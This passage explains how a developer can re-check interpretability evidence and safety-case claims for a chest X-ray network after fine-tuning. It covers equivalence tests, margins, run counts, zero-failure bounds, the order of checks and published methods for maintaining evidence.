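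This calculation works for squared distances but not for overlap scores such as IoU. It also requires the same X-rays throughout. If the X-rays have to differ, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) suggests explaining two separate samples with one model, as a control, to see how much the explanations disagree. All the samples should be the same size, because smaller ones give noisier results.

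If two runs on the same data give very different heatmaps, the developer has to make new ones from the exact weights in use, even if most of the drift is random. It is often better to compare the summary that the claim depends on, such as the effect of painting over the markers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) audits networks for shortcuts using correlations between regional attribution scores, and most of these correlations were highly stable across seeds, even though attribution maps can vary.

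### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

To check the user study, the developer needs evidence that the new heatmaps resemble the old ones. Suppose the developer runs both models on the same X-rays and measures the share of each heatmap that falls inside the lungs. The average difference between the models is −0.01, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.20.

With 40 X-rays, a standard test finds no significant difference, but the 90% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.06 to 0.04, so the share could have fallen by six percentage points. Small tests often find no significant difference because they can't detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about compressed models that developers describe as nearly lossless, and commits in advance not to read such a result as equivalence.

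An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first fixes a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because there are two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

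Suppose the developer had decided that radiologists wouldn't notice a change of 0.03. The interval from the 40 X-rays extends beyond ±0.03, so it doesn't rule out a noticeable change. With 400 X-rays and the same average and spread, the interval would be about −0.027 to 0.007. This is within ±0.03, so the developer could treat the average share as unchanged.

#### Choosing the margin

A developer has to choose the margin for equivalence before comparing the models, because the margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by their loss. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. Two copies of one design that differed only in their random seed had significantly different losses, so a significant difference doesn't prove that anything important changed.

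Some researchers derive the margin from measured variation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe using a margin of 0.03, twice the tolerance of 0.015 it had measured across layers. For safety evidence, it seems better to base the margin on the consequences, because a margin based on variation would be wide for an unstable training method. If drift between seeds alone exceeds the margin, the claim needs new evidence after every training run.

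#### X-rays or training runs?

The 400 X-rays support a conclusion about one set of weights, which is all the hospital needs to deploy that version. To claim that yearly retraining will preserve the heatmaps, the developer has to test several training runs, because that claim is about the training method.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show how many runs an equivalence test can require. Two methods of training an image model had AUCs within 0.006 of each other, but with only two runs per method, the test couldn't establish that they were equivalent within 0.01. Given how much the runs varied, the test had only about a 3% chance of establishing this. An 80% chance would require about twelve runs per method, even if the methods were truly equal. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of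 the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples it.

Estimates from so few runs are very uncertain. The estimate of twelve runs has a 95% interval of 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs per method, even when their formula gives a smaller number.

### What zero failures can show

An average can stay the same while individual cases change a lot. In the heatmap example, the standard deviation of 0.20 means that the values for many X-rays changed by far more than 0.03. For the marker audit, the developer therefore counts failures, meaning X-rays on which painting over the marker changes the probability by more than 0.05.

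If the adapted model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it has no failures on 300 X-rays is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 0.05 when p ≈ 0.01, so if no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of X-rays, so it would be about 10% for 30 X-rays and about 0.1% for 3,000.

A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the safety case allows at most 1%, the audit doesn't support it, though it hasn't shown that the true rate is above 1%. The developer can plan a larger audit or retrain the network. Adding X-rays one at a time until the bound looks acceptable would make the bound invalid.

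The calculation assumes that the X-rays are independent and randomly sampled from those the hospital will see. Ten X-rays of one patient provide much less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients. Random samples also miss rare cases. Suppose the network relies on handwritten markers, which appear on one X-ray in 500. A sample of 300 X-rays then has a 55% chance of including none with a marker. The developer should test a separate set of X-rays with handwritten markers and leave it out of the calculation.

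### In what order should the checks run?

The cheapest checks should come first, because an early failure can make later ones pointless:

1. Confirm which layers were really frozen, by comparing the two models' weights and their activations on a few old X-rays. This takes minutes.
2. Rerun the marker audit and the probe, and measure how well the SAE reconstructs the new activations.
3. Search for behaviour that fine-tuning added.
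4. Fine-tune again with a second seed and compare the drift.
5. Ask people to check the feature labels.
6. Repeat the user study, if it is still in doubt.

If the network fails the marker audit at step 2, the hospital will have to retrain it, and a user study of the rejected version would waste the radiologists' time.

Step 3 isn't tied to any item in the file, so it is easy to forget. The adapted network might now rely on chest drains, which often appear on X-rays of patients already under treatment, and none of the four items would reveal this. The developer can start with the X-rays on which the two models disagree most. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* presents DeltaXplainer, a tool that describes such disagreements as rules. Applied to patient records, it might find that the models differ mainly for patients over 80 whose X-rays came from a portable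 machine. After the first adaptation, the developer can also list the final-layer features whose output weights rose most. After the second, a crosscoder may find changes inside the network.

#### When to redo the whole file

A developer should redo everything in any of three cases. The first is when an item marked "keep" fails a test on the old inputs. Nothing it depends on was supposed to have changed, so the list of dependencies must be wrong, and the other verdicts based on it are no longer reliable. The second is when the search finds an important influence that no item in the file covers, such as the chest drains. The third is when the meaning of the output changes, for instance if the second hospital uses the score to decide who goes to intensive care.

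Ordinary failures need smaller repairs. If the old probe fails but a new one works, the developer only needs to replace the probe. The developer should always compare the fine-tuned model with the model the evidence came from, because small changes can accumulate over successive rounds of fine-tuning.

### Published methods for parts of the procedure

Safety engineers were working on how to find the evidence affected by a system change before machine learning researchers began working on retesting explanations. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) notes that developers traditionally do this by hand, and proposes software that highlights some of the affected parts.

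*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to machine learning. Its method turns each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula and gives it tags such as "braking distance". When a factory changes the speed of a driverless vehicle, the developer can search for the relevant tags to find the evidence to recheck, and the software can recalculate some of the formulas. If all the evidence still holds, the developer only updates the stored values. If some fails, the developer tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits, people have to restructure it.

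The hospital could tag its file with layer numbers and data sources in the same way. However, a search can only find dependencies that someone has recorded. Cheng and colleagues describe a prototype but don't measure how often it misses affected evidence. Picardi and colleagues don't expect the impact assessment in transfer assurance to be automatic at all. It seems sensible for software to produce the first list and for people to look for what it left out.

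Other methods retest behaviour without a prediction of what a change should affect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, its prompts or its documents change. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) counts negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and finds them even after very slight changes to training. The same count would suit the marker audit, because three X-rays could fail before fine-tuning and three different ones afterwards, leaving the total unchanged.

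The Explanation Reliability Index comes closest to a regression test for explanations. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define it as

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change. One version, ERI-M, compares successive checkpoints or runs with different seeds. A distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8. If the developer multiplies all the attribution scores by ten, the distance becomes 2.5 and the score drops to 0.29, so the scores need a common scale before anyone compares them. A method that produces the same heatmap for every network would score a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to complement tests of faithfulness, not to replace them.

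The hospital needs both a score like ERI-M and tags. The score can detect that the hospital's heatmaps changed, but not which claims in the file the change affects. Tags identify claims that might be affected, but don't show whether those claims are still true.

### Does this cost as much as starting again?

Updating the explanations sometimes takes nearly as long as producing them did. Suppose the original file took 50 working days: 3 for the audit, 2 for the probe, 15 for the feature labels and 30 for the user study. After the first adaptation, the checks, the new audit, the short session with readers and the search for additions might take 11 days. After the second, the developer has to repeat the user study and check all the labels, which could easily bring the total to 45 days. These figures are invented, but people's time would probably be the largest part of the work in a real case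 too.

The objection is therefore weak for the first adaptation and fairly strong for the second. A developer who expects to lose the user study could start again straight away, but should still search for additions, since rebuilding the same four items wouldn't reveal the chest drains. The hospital could also decide that a small gain in accuracy from training all the layers isn't worth another 34 days of work.

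Later updates should take less work, because the developer can reuse the list of dependencies, the test scripts and the margins. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case for automated driving that is designed with retraining in mind. When the perception network changes, the developer rechecks certain limits on its errors using the same test data, and software can recalculate the broader claims from those limits. The hospital could organise its file similarly. It could store the activations from the marker audit and separate the user study's findings about reading the display from its findings about catching this network's mistakes. The findings about reading the display may still hold after many updates, so only those about catching mistakes would need to be tested with new readers each time.
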